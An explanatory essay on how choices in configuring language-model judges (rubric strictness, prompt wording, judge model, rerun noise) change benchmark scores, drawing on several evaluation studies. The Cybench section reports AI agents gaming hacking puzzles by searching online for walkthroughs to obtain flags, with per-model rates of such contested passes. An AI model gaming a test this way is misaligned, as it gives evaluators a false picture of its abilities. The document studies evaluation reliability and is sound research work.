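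Accountants and forecasters know this problem well. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with bank stress tests and loan-loss forecasts, points out that replacing inputs one at a time explains the whole gap between two forecasts but credits each input with an amount that depends on the order. The remedy is to average over all possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. For two decisions, let $S_{00}$ be the score with both lenient, $S_{10}$ the score with only the first strict, $S_{01}$ the score with only the second strict, and $S_{11}$ the score with both strict. The first decision's share of the drop is

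$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(S_{00}-S_{10}) + (S_{01}-S_{11})\big].$$

Here evasion gets (11 + 5)/2 = 8 points and partial compliance gets (10 + 4)/2 = 7 points, which add up to the full 15.

With $k$ decisions there are $2^k$ combinations to score, so ten decisions would need 1,024. For all-must-pass rubrics, Asgari and colleagues proved that splitting each failed item equally among the checks it failed gives the exact result. Splitting the twelve shared answers assigns six to each decision, which gives 16 passes lost to evasion and 14 to partial compliance, the same 8 and 7 points as before. This shortcut uses the judge's stored verdicts on each check, so it requires no further grading.

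The calculation assumes that the judge would answer a check the same way whichever other checks were in the rubric. This was close to true for the judge Asgari and colleagues used. When they put the same check into shorter and longer lists, 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers changed, compared with 0% to 3.2% when they reran a rubric unchanged.

An averaged share is useful for dividing up a gap, but it doesn't predict the effect of changing one decision. If the scoring is fully strict, relaxing only the rule on evasion restores ten passes, not the averaged sixteen. With only two decisions, it is probably better to report all four scores.

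Decisions can also interact the other way. If the rubric tolerates one failed check per answer, an answer with two contested checks may pass when only one of them is read strictly and fail when both are. Testing the decisions one at a time would then show no effect.

### Cybench: does a pass count if the agent searched for the answer?

The same arithmetic applies when the disputed decision is about how an agent reached its result. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles where the agent must find a hidden string of text called a flag. The original grader was ordinary software, not a language model, and it accepted a correct flag whether the agent broke into the system or found the solution in a published walkthrough.

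*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 of these puzzles and audited how they got their flags. A language-model judge read each transcript, a program searched it for suspicious commands, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 runs, or 41.5%. The audit found signs of cheating in 78 of those passes, mostly web searches for walkthroughs or solutions. Counting those 78 as failures lowers the score to 132 of 506, or 26.1%. The dependent share is 78 of 210 passes, or 37%.

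It varied enormously between models:

| Model | Passes out of 23 | Passes without signs of cheating | Dependent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 80% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tie for second place under the lenient count. Under the strict count, they are seven puzzles apart and Claude Opus 4.8 falls to eighth. Each model tried each puzzle only once, and Kouremetis and colleagues advise against interpreting differences of four puzzles or fewer, but this gap is larger.

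The contested passes were also concentrated in a few puzzles. Five of the 23 puzzles had no clean solution from any model in these runs, and they accounted for 40 of the 78 contested passes. Dropping them would remove about half of the contested passes.

The strict count of 26.1% is how often the agents reached the flag without any sign of looking for the answer. Whether that is the right measure for these runs is debatable, since nobody had told the agents not to search. It is also not the share of puzzles the models could solve unaided, because the audit counted a search for a walkthrough as cheating even if it returned nothing, and an agent that searched might have managed without. When the agents received a strict warning against cheating, their clean solutions rose to 34.4%, and those of Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 8 to 14.

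The number of contested passes depends heavily on how the auditors define them. In an earlier audit of Cybench, the US standards agency NIST looked for runs in which an agent had actually solved a puzzle by finding its flag or a walkthrough online. It found four such runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. The models and test conditions also differed, so the definition explains only part of the gap.

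### CrucibleBench: removing the parts that depend on a judge

Even when nobody has isolated a particular framing decision, evaluators may know which parts of the score rely on a language model. They can then remove those parts and check whether the ranking changes.

*MUD as AI evaluation and LLM judge distortion*, a LessWrong post by a group of independent researchers, describes this test on their benchmark, CrucibleBench. The researchers put 13 models into a MUD (a text-based adventure game) with 12 rooms and four computer-controlled characters, and gave the models social goals such as winning a character's trust. Each model played 50 games, for 650 in total. Fixed rules determined most of the scoring, but two of the four dimensions relied on Gemini Flash Lite to label what the models said.

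The ranking without those two dimensions had a correlation of 0.70 with the original, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from third to ninth. It belongs to the same model family as the judge, which raises suspicion of favouritism, but Davisb135, one of the researchers, wrote in *Can a MUD evaluate LLMs?* that the result wasn't proof of bias.

Counting Model A's contested items the other way changes only how those items are interpreted, but removing half of the dimensions also changes what the benchmark measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro might be better at the skills the judge was labelling than at those that remained, in which case its fall in the ranking would be weak evidence about the judge. The top models' confidence intervals also overlapped, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance.

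The removal also leaves some of the judge's influence in place, because the judge's labels determined how much the game's characters trusted or suspected the model as play went on. A different judge would have led to different games, and rescoring the saved transcripts cannot recreate them.

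## Rescoring the same answers under other framings

CrucibleBench is unusual because its judge can influence what the candidate does. In most benchmarks the judge sees an answer only after the candidate has finished, so an evaluator can save the answers, score them with several judge setups and compare the results. Since the answers are the same each time, any difference in scores must come from the setups or from the random variation a judge shows when it repeats the same task.

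### Designing the comparison

The alternative setups should be ones that a reasonable benchmark author might have used. The list of framing decisions drawn from the judge's written reasons is a good source, since both readings of each are defensible. An instruction to pass every answer isn't defensible, so a large score change under it would reveal nothing about the published score.

The evaluator should write down the alternative framings before running any of them. Someone who has already seen the results can keep only the framings that barely move the score and call the benchmark robust, or keep the ones that favour a particular model.

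The next step is to run every combination of the choices, which statisticians call a factorial design. Suppose the open questions are whether to fail evasive answers, partial compliance, and harmful words spoken by a fictional character. Three two-way decisions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 setups. With 200 answers from each of two models, that makes 3,200 verdicts, or about $96 at three cents each. Changing one decision at a time would take only four setups, but it would miss interactions between decisions.

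Crossing also gives every answer eight verdicts, which lets the evaluator trace each change to its cause. If all eight agree, none of the three decisions matters for that answer. If the answer passes in the four setups that are lenient on evasion and fails in the four that are strict, its verdict depends only on the evasion decision.

Comparing verdicts item by item is more precise than comparing two scores from different sets of items. If $a$ of $N$ items go from fail to pass and $b$ go from pass to fail, the standard error of the net change (its typical error from the luck of which items are in the benchmark) is

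$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{N}}.$$

In the earlier example with 200 items, 12 verdicts went up and 18 went down, for a net change of −3 points. The standard error is 2.7 points. If the two setups had graded separate samples of 200 items, the standard error would have been 4.6 points.

Each alternative framing should also change only one thing, which can be difficult. *Behind Aggregate Scores* recommends choosing the alternatives in advance and tests combinations of three framing choices on the same answers. One of its setups asks the judge for a verdict without reasoning, but it drops the instruction to look for errors too, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of any difference.

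### Multiverse analysis

The idea of rerunning an analysis under every reasonable set of choices comes from psychology, where Steegen et al. (2016) named it multiverse analysis. Before analysing their data, researchers usually exclude some participants, group others and combine answers into scores, and different choices produce different datasets. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to the method, observes that researchers can often defend such choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

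Steegen et al. tried the method on a 2013 study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, which had found that women's religiosity varied with fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Preparing the data had involved five debatable choices, such as which days of the cycle to count as fertile. After excluding inconsistent combinations of choices, Steegen et al. had 120 reasonable versions of the first dataset. The original version gave a statistically significant result (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 versions did.

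One of the five choices closely resembles a framing decision. The survey asked about relationship status, and one of the four answers was "dating or involved with only one partner". Someone who picks it could reasonably count as single or as being in a relationship. In a second dataset, which also covered social attitudes, the effect on those attitudes was significant in nearly every version when women who gave that answer were counted as single, and in none when they were counted as being in relationships.

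Steegen et al. point out that a clearer survey question would have removed this choice and cut the 120 versions to 40. A clearer rubric can do the same for a benchmark if the judge follows it. They also explain why it isn't enough to fix the analysis before seeing the data. This stops researchers from picking a flattering result, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable version would have given a different one.

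Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, propose committing in advance to the whole set of reasonable analyses, meaning those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and aren't redundant. Their main example is a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Critics had published four letters, each arguing for a different analysis that made the effect disappear. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 reasonable analyses and found a significant effect in 37, so readers could see that the result was fragile without deciding which critic was right.

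The rule about redundancy doesn't transfer well to judges. An analyst can drop one of two nearly identical formulas because they are mathematically guaranteed to give nearly identical results. Two paraphrases of a judge instruction look just as redundant, but a language model may score the same answers differently under each.

### Twelve prompts for one judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, rescored the same HarmBench responses under 12 different judge prompts. Six models responded once to each of 400 harmful requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response as harmful or not under each prompt.

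The prompts varied in two ways. Half told the judge to break the response into separate claims and assess each one, and half asked for a single overall assessment. Half also gave the judge an expert persona, such as a "senior AI safety evaluator". Zhang worded each of the four combinations in three ways, keeping the meaning the same. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request.

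The table gives the percentage of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge labelled harmful.

| Judge prompt | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, persona | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 21.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Overall, persona | 29.0 | 23.0 | 37.4 |
| Overall, no persona | 31.8 | 20.3 | 37.5 |

The same responses scored from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the framing, a swing of 24.2 points. Rewording alone, with both choices held fixed, changed the rate by up to 20.1 points. GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (which was also one of the candidates) and Kimi K2.5 had overall swings of 14 to 19 points. MiniMax M2's swing was 4.2 points and GPT-4.1's only 2.1, presumably because few of their responses were open to dispute.

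The two deliberate choices had surprisingly little effect. Averaged over all six models, the harmful rate was 10.7% with claim-by-claim prompts and 13.6% with overall ones, and 11.4% with a persona and 12.9% without. The differences in wording, which Zhang intended to be meaningless, had the largest effect. Averaged over the same models and the four prompts in each column of the table, the rate was 11.0% for the first wordings, 8.4% for the second and 17.0% for the third.

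For five of the six models, the third wording gave the highest rate in all four combinations. Zhang ran each prompt only once, but random variation probably doesn't explain such a consistent pattern. Zhang suggests that phrases in the third wordings, such as "seasoned content safety specialist", made the judge stricter. That can't be the whole explanation, because the third wording also gave the highest rate in the prompts with no persona, one of which just tells the judge to determine whether responses contain harmful content based on a rubric. The cause may lie in the accompanying messages that present each request and response, which the paper describes but, unlike the system prompts, doesn't print.

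If an evaluator writes one strict prompt and one lenient prompt and finds a ten-point difference, some or all of it could come from incidental wording rather than from the framing decision. A sensible precaution is to write two or three paraphrases of each prompt and check that the gap between strict and lenient prompts is larger than the gaps between paraphrases of the same prompt.

The ranking of the models changed much less than their scores. Zhang compared the rankings from each pair of prompts using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The mean tau was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so the rankings from two prompts differed on fewer than one pair on average. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rates close enough that their order sometimes switched.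 GLM-5 had the higher rate under nine prompts and Sonnet under two, and they tied under one.

Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which of the 12 prompts is most accurate. He reasonably concludes that the benchmark is under-specified. A developer who wanted to present DeepSeek V3 as safe could choose the prompt that gives 13.3%, a critic could choose the one that gives 37.5%, and both could truthfully describe their prompts in the same words.

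A supplementary test in the same paper shows why it is important to test every combination of choices. It used three judge models but gave each one different prompts. GLM-5 graded with the third wordings and labelled 14.2% of responses harmful. Sonnet graded with the first two claim-by-claim wordings and labelled 7.9% harmful, so GLM-5 looks nearly twice as strict. But when Sonnet graded with the third wordings in the main experiment, it labelled 17.0% harmful, which makes it stricter than GLM-5 on matching prompts.

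### How much of the swing comes from copyright?

HarmBench's 400 requests fall into seven categories, and Zhang reports how far the harmful rate in each category moved across the 12 prompts. Multiplying that range by the category's share of the 400 requests gives the most the category could move the overall harmful rate. This calculation isn't in Zhang's paper.

| Category | Requests | Swing in the category (points) | Largest effect on the total (points) |
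|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| General harm | 22 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rescoring the answers under different prompts could change the total by up to 9.9 points through the copyright category and by up to 2.7 points through the other six categories combined. The total could therefore change by at most 12.6 points, and possibly less, because the prompt that is strictest about copyright may not be the strictest about cybercrime.

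The actual swing is close to it. Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate was 5.7% under the most lenient prompt and 17.6% under the strictest, a difference of 11.9 points. If the other categories accounted for at most 2.7 of those points, copyright accounted for at least 9.2, or over three-quarters. This split is approximate because the paper's figures aren't fully consistent. The average rates by category combine to about 9.4%, while the average over models and prompts is 12.2%.

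Copyright is probably so sensitive because the definition of harm doesn't suit it. A bomb recipe is clearly specific, actionable information that enables harm, but it is much less clear whether a paraphrase or short quotation of a protected text is. The judge has to decide, and small changes in wording seem to be enough to change its decision.

HarmBench's developers avoided this problem. *HarmBench* (2024) explains that a language model classifies responses to the other requests, but a program checks the copyright responses for protected material by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. *Badllama 3* (2024) points out that this sets a different standard for copyright, because a failed attempt to recite a protected text doesn't count as harmful, while a failed attempt to write malware does.

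An evaluator who follows HarmBench's procedure would therefore avoid most of the swing that Zhang measured. Without the copyright requests, the remaining 300 requests could move the average by at most 3.5 points, though individual models might move more. Anyone who applies one general harm prompt to all 400 requests, as Zhang did, risks the full swing.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges with similar accuracy were not equally forgiving. The judges graded 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects. Each judge was given the question, the answer and the reference answer, and had to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. The study tested every combination of ten judge models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60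 setups.

Average accuracy was 96.5%, and no setup fell below 92.7%. These figures somewhat overstate accuracy, because the majority verdict counted as correct wherever at least 90% of the setups agreed. All 60 setups agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, so they were all automatically scored as correct on those. Vaugrante and Hagendorff settled the 47 most disputed answers by hand. These made up under 8% of the benchmark but accounted for 79% of the errors.

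The paper also reports each judge's leniency, which it defines as the share of the judge's errors that are undeserved passes. Leniency averaged 81.3% with the minimal prompt and 52.4% with the most detailed one, a drop of 28.9 points. Switching between judge models changed it by up to 56.1 points, from 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Lower reasoning effort made almost no difference.

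These figures are shares of a small number of errors, not changes in the score. The next table shows the effect of prompt detail as counts, calculated from the reported error totals. Each column covers 12,000 verdicts.

| | Minimal prompt | Most detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Undeserved passes | 330 | 249 |
| Undeserved fails | 76 | 226 |
| All errors | 406 | 475 |
| Leniency | 81.3% | 52.4% |

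The detailed prompt produced 81 fewer undeserved passes and 150 more undeserved fails, so the judges passed 231 fewer answers and the candidate's score fell by 1.9 points. This matches the paper's item-by-item figures, in which 2.5% of verdicts changed from pass to fail and 0.6% from fail to pass.

The same conversion gives a more serious result for the two judge models. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed so many wrong answers that it overstated the candidate's score by about 5.6 points, while GPT-5.6 Terra understated it by about 0.8. Switching from the Gemini judge to the GPT judge would therefore lower the score by 6.4 points, although both were about 95% accurate. The Gemini judge may have favoured the candidate, which was also a Gemini model, but there is no way to tell with only one candidate in the experiment.

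The judges may have been stricter under the longest prompt because of one of its rules rather than its level of detail. That prompt requires them to check the reasoning behind an answer and to mark the whole answer false for one critical error, even if the final result looks plausible. The minimal prompt has no such rule. An answer with the right result and faulty reasoning could therefore fail under the longest prompt and pass under the minimal one, and both verdicts would follow the instructions. Some of the 150 extra undeserved fails may come from this framing decision rather than from judges' mistakes. Rescoring the answers with an equally detailed prompt that lacks the rule would show how many.

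The choice of rating scale can also be a framing decision. In the toxicity task, the same ten models used four different scales, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted the ratings to a range of 1 to 7 to compare them with human ratings. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated the sentences 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the likely reason is that zero suggests "neutral" but was meant as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. More detailed prompts reduced the effect.

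### The same prompt can have opposite effects on different judges

Zhang varied the prompt for a single judge, so it isn't clear how far his results apply to other judges. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested each of nine prompting strategies on four judge models. The judges gave about 1.07 million ratings from 1 to 5 to translations, summaries, answers to questions and other texts in 27 languages. People wrote most of these texts.

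In the study, the choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the total variation in ratings and the choice of strategy for 1.2%. The interaction between them, meaning how much a strategy's effect differs from judge to judge, accounted for 5.6%. So knowing which strategy an evaluator used is little help in predicting the ratings unless one also knows the judge.

Translating the judge's instructions from English into the language of the text is the clearest example. This raised the average rating from Gemma 3 by 0.83 points, but lowered it by 0.32 for Aya Expanse and by 0.20 and 0.10 for two Qwen models. These changes largely cancel out, so the average over the four judges rises by only 0.05. For texts in Yoruba, Aya's ratings fell by 2.16 points, more than half the length of the scale.

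Gemma's ratings may have risen partly because the plain English prompt worked badly for it. With that prompt, Gemma gave much lower ratings than the other judges, for example an average of 2.29 for answers to questions, but its ratings were in line with theirs under the other strategies. Poor translations could account for some of the drops, since native speakers checked only some of the translated prompts. All four judges are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier.

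Human ratings of one set of translations suggest that framing can change how well a judge's ratings agree with human ones, as well as shift them along the scale. Of four strategies compared, translating the instructions gave Gemma its highest correlation with the human ratings (0.455) and Aya its lowest (0.219). A developer who replaces the judge model therefore can't assume that the old sensitivity results still hold, and should include the judge model among the choices to cross.

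### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of rigid scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have greatly exaggerated how sensitive language models are to wording. They gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks in 12 phrasings, and scored the answers with traditional automatic rules and with a language-model judge.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the traditional rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the phrasing, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The traditional method often failed to credit correct answers in an unexpected form, and some phrasings produced more of these answers than others. The rankings of the four open-weight models also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between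 phrasings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of the answers, and their grades closely matched the judge's. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so a language model is not the only way to get stable results.

This is good evidence about candidates, but it doesn't bear on the experiments described above. Hua and colleagues changed the candidate's question and kept the judge's instructions fixed. Zhang, Vaugrante and Hagendorff, and Mehrabi and colleagues changed the judge's instructions and kept the question fixed, so the candidate's sensitivity to wording can't have affected their results.

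The judge in Hua and colleagues' study also had an easy task, since it only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference. When they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, no model's average accuracy changed by more than 0.8 points. Such a small change is expected when the criterion leaves little to interpret, and it doesn't show that scores would be as stable under rubrics for harm, helpfulness or quality.

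A version of the objection could still apply to judges at the parsing step, where a new prompt might change how many replies the program can read without changing the judge's assessment of any answer. In Zhang's experiment, the program failed to read 4.6% of replies overall and between 3.6% and 5.4% for individual prompts, a range far too narrow to explain a 24-point swing.

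## Separating a framing effect from the judge's random variation

A score can also change because the same judge can give different verdicts on the same answer under the same instructions. Some of the verdicts that differ between two setups would therefore also have differed between two runs of the same setup. Zhang could not measure this variation because he ran each of the 12 prompts only once. An evaluator has to run each setup again on the same answers to measure it. A setup's rerun disagreement is the percentage of verdicts that differ between two of its runs.

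### Why identical input gets different verdicts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks one. At temperature 1 it draws at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so in theory it gives the same reply to the same prompt every time.

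Some evaluation software never sets the judge's temperature. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined the open-source safety-evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which left its judge at the provider's default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, pass/fail verdicts on borderline items disagreed up to about half the time. When Tamba set the temperature to 0 and also restricted the model to its most probable token, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting, so their users can't apply even this partial fix.

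Variation at temperature 0 comes from the arithmetic. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the computer groups its calculations. Batch size varies with server load, and Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab who identify this as the main cause of the variation. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token. A judge that writes several paragraphs of reasoning before its verdict has many chances to diverge in this way.

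People who run a judge on their own hardware can avoid this random variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes a model's output repeatable but slows it by about 34% on average. A trivial change of wording can still alter a repeatable judge's verdict on a close call, so evaluators still need to test paraphrases of each prompt.

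### Excess change

The change rate between two setups includes changes that a rerun would have produced anyway. Excess change removes them by subtracting the average of the two setups' rerun disagreements. If $D_{AB}$ is the change rate between a run of setup A and a run of setup B, and $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$ are the two rerun disagreements, then

$$\text{excess change} = D_{AB} - \tfrac12\,(D_{AA} + D_{BB}).$$

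In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Louise Yorke compared Arena-Hard's default judge instructions with a version that asks for the verdict label without reasoning. The two setups gave different outcomes on 41.6% of prompts. Rerun disagreement was 21.2% for the default setup and 5.6% for the label-only setup, an average of 13.4%. The excess change is therefore 41.6 − 13.4 = 28.2 percentage points.

The calculation needs a rerun of each setup because one can vary much more between runs than the other. Suppose setup A passes an item half the time and setup B always passes it. A run of A and a run of B will disagree half the time. Two runs of A will also disagree half the time, so subtracting only A's rerun disagreement gives zero, as if the framing had no effect. Two runs of B never disagree, so the average rerun disagreement is 25%, and subtracting that average leaves a framing effect of 25 percentage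 points.

More generally, suppose that on one item setup A gives verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ and setup B gives it with probability $q_k$. If the runs are independent, the expected excess change on that item is

$$\Big(1-\sum_k p_k q_k\Big) - \tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big) - \tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_k q_k^2\Big) = \tfrac12\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2.$$

Excess change is zero only if the two setups give every verdict with the same probability. Because it squares the differences in probability, it isn't the percentage of items affected by the framing. An item that always passes under one setup and always fails under the other contributes the full 100 points. An item whose chance of passing falls from 60% to 40% contributes only 4 points, although its expected contribution to the score falls by 20. Modest shifts on items with unsteady verdicts therefore add very little to excess change, so the net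 change in the score is worth checking too.

### Arena-Hard: a steady score and unsteady outcomes

Yorke used the 500 coding and mathematics prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, with saved answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini (the candidate) and o3-mini (the baseline). The judge, GPT-4.1, compared each pair of answers in both orders and gave each comparison one of five verdicts, from −2 (baseline significantly better) to 2 (candidate significantly better). The candidate won a prompt if the average of the two verdicts was above zero, lost if it was below zero, and tied if it was exactly zero.

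The eight setups were the combinations of three two-way choices. The judge used either Arena-Hard's own criteria or criteria that put accuracy first. It either reasoned before the verdict or gave only the label. It received either no description of the task or a sentence calling the task coding assistance. Yorke ran every setup twice and the default a third time, for a total of 17 runs, on a single day in October 2026 with a fixed version of the judge at temperature 0.

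The three default runs scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. The score moved by only about a point, but 21.2% of the outcomes differed between one default run and another. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards the candidate and 49 towards the baseline, so the changes largely cancelled out in the score.

The table compares four of the alternatives with the default setup.

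| Alternative setup | Net change in score | Change rate | Its own rerun disagreement | Excess change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy-first criteria | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Label only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy-first and label only | −4.0 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |

Without reruns, an evaluator might report that the accuracy-first criteria changed 27% of the outcomes. About three-quarters of that is disagreement that also appears when the judge is rerun unchanged. The remaining 6.7 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.1) are probably a real effect of the criteria. An evaluator looking only at the score would have missed it, because the score moved by half a point, which is less than the difference between some of the default runs.

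The coding description was true of the 253 coding prompts and false of the 247 mathematics prompts. The excess change was 2.2 points on the coding prompts, with an interval that included zero, and 5.5 points on the mathematics prompts. Giving the judge an accurate description therefore had no clear effect, and most of the overall excess change seems to come from giving it a false one.

The label-only setup mainly produced more ties than the default, 43.5% of prompts compared with 18.5%. Under the label-only setup, 31.4% of prompts became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties, and only 4.0% switched from one winner to the other. The setups differ mostly in whether a small advantage counts as a win, a framing decision that neither prompt specifies. A benchmark that discards ties would lose over twice as many prompts under the label-only setup.

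That setup also gave much more consistent results on reruns, but this doesn't make it more accurate. Yorke had no human labels and could check only a handful of prompts against known answers. On one programming prompt in an earlier set of runs, the judge in its default setup gave a decisive win to a program that failed all three worked examples in the question, over one that passed them all. A rerun three months later reversed the verdict. With the accuracy-first criteria, the judge favoured the working program, but one case is little evidence of how often those criteria would help.

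Outcomes changed most often between reruns when the average verdict was close to zero. Yorke used one default run to measure each prompt's margin (the distance of its average verdict from zero), then counted the outcomes that changed between the other two default runs. 43.4% of outcomes changed at a margin of zero, 33.8% at 0.5, 17.6% at 1, and about 5% at 1.5 and 2.

Changing the instructions affected clear wins too. Averaged over the seven alternatives, excess change was 18.8 points at a margin of zero, rose to 23.4 at a margin of 1, and was still 7.6 and 10.3 at the two highest margins. So a decisive verdict is a fairly good sign that a rerun will give the same result, but a weaker sign that another reasonable setup will. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results kept the same outcome in all 17 runs.

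Even this small movement in the score can change a model's rank when scores are close together. When Yorke ranked the three default runs against Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th. Several models ranked near it scored within about two points of one another.

Yorke had also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in May. The score moved by only 0.2 points, but 38.3% of the outcomes changed, 19.0 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 was rerun. Gemini was not rerun, so the 19.0-point excess accounts only for GPT-4.1's variation between runs. The excess would be higher if Gemini varies less between runs than GPT-4.1, and lower if it varies more.

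### JudgeSense: rewording compared with repetition

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, applied the same subtraction to 25 judge models. Their benchmark has 880 items from existing human-labelled collections. Each item has two instructions meant to ask the same question in different words. For example, one asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". Each judge grades every item twice under each wording.

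The reported figure is how often the judge agrees with itself across the two wordings, minus how often it agrees with itself when the wording stays the same. This is excess change with the sign reversed. The table gives the averages as excess change and leaves out judges that were too inconsistent on repeats.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Items | Judges included | Excess change from rewording (points) |
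|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 250 | 24 | 5.7 |
| Pick the better response | A or B | 130 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Pick the more relevant passage | A or B | 250 | 24 | 3.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treated framing effects under 2 points as too small to matter in practice. They widened their margins of error because seven of the 25 judges came from one company, and related models may share weaknesses. With the wider margins, the effects on coherence and factual accuracy were still clearly above 2 points, while those on the other two tasks were not.

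Coherence shows the largest effect partly because its five-point scale gives the judge more ratings to switch between. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the effect fell from 18.1 points to 7.4, which was still the largest of the four but no longer by much. Many rubrics use five-point scales, so anyone who relies on exact ratings should expect an effect closer to 18.1 points.

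#### When a noisy judge looks stable

On the coherence task, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating under both wordings for 66.8% of items and never changed a rating on a repeat, so its excess change was 33.2 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating under both wordings for 62.8% of items, but it gave the same rating on only 63.0% of repeats, so its excess change was 0.2 percentage points.

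DeepSeek's ratings may barely depend on the wording, but its low excess change is not enough to show this. When a judge's ratings vary widely across repeated runs, the two wordings produce overlapping distributions, and the squared differences between them are very small. In a discarded pilot, a misconfigured setting lowered agreement on repeats to 86.4% and hid the whole effect of rewording.

Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of repeats. This rule excluded 11 of the 98 judge-task combinations. It isn't neutral, because agreement on repeats is part of the quantity it filters, so they also report the averages without it. Without the rule, the average for coherence falls from 18.1 to 15.8 points, preference falls from 4.5 to 4.2, relevance rises from 3.4 to 3.9, and factual accuracy stays at 5.7.

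None of Yorke's comparisons would pass this rule, since the default setup agreed with itself on only 78.8% of prompts. Rejecting them all seems too strict, because noise shrinks excess change towards zero, so a result as large as 28.2 points is still good evidence of an effect. The rule is more useful as a warning about small results, such as the 2.2 points for coding prompts with an accurate description.

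The software around the judge can add random variation, as a noisy model does. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly, its agreement across wordings on coherence fell from 79% to 56%. But its agreement on repeats fell further, from almost 100% to 68%, so excess change shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4. Developers should therefore measure excess change in the same software they will use to run the judge.

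#### Why the first version failed

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after reviewers found serious faults. They had described its 75 items as coming from existing benchmarks, but the items were hardcoded in the program. The correct answer came first in every pairwise item, so a judge that always chose A would get all of those items right.

Another fault, easy to repeat in any comparison of framings, was that "yes" meant opposite things under different instructions. One instruction asked whether a response contained errors, while the others asked whether it was accurate, so a judge that answered both questions correctly appeared to contradict itself. The apparent inconsistency was almost the same for every judge, which suggested that the fault was in the benchmark and not in the models.

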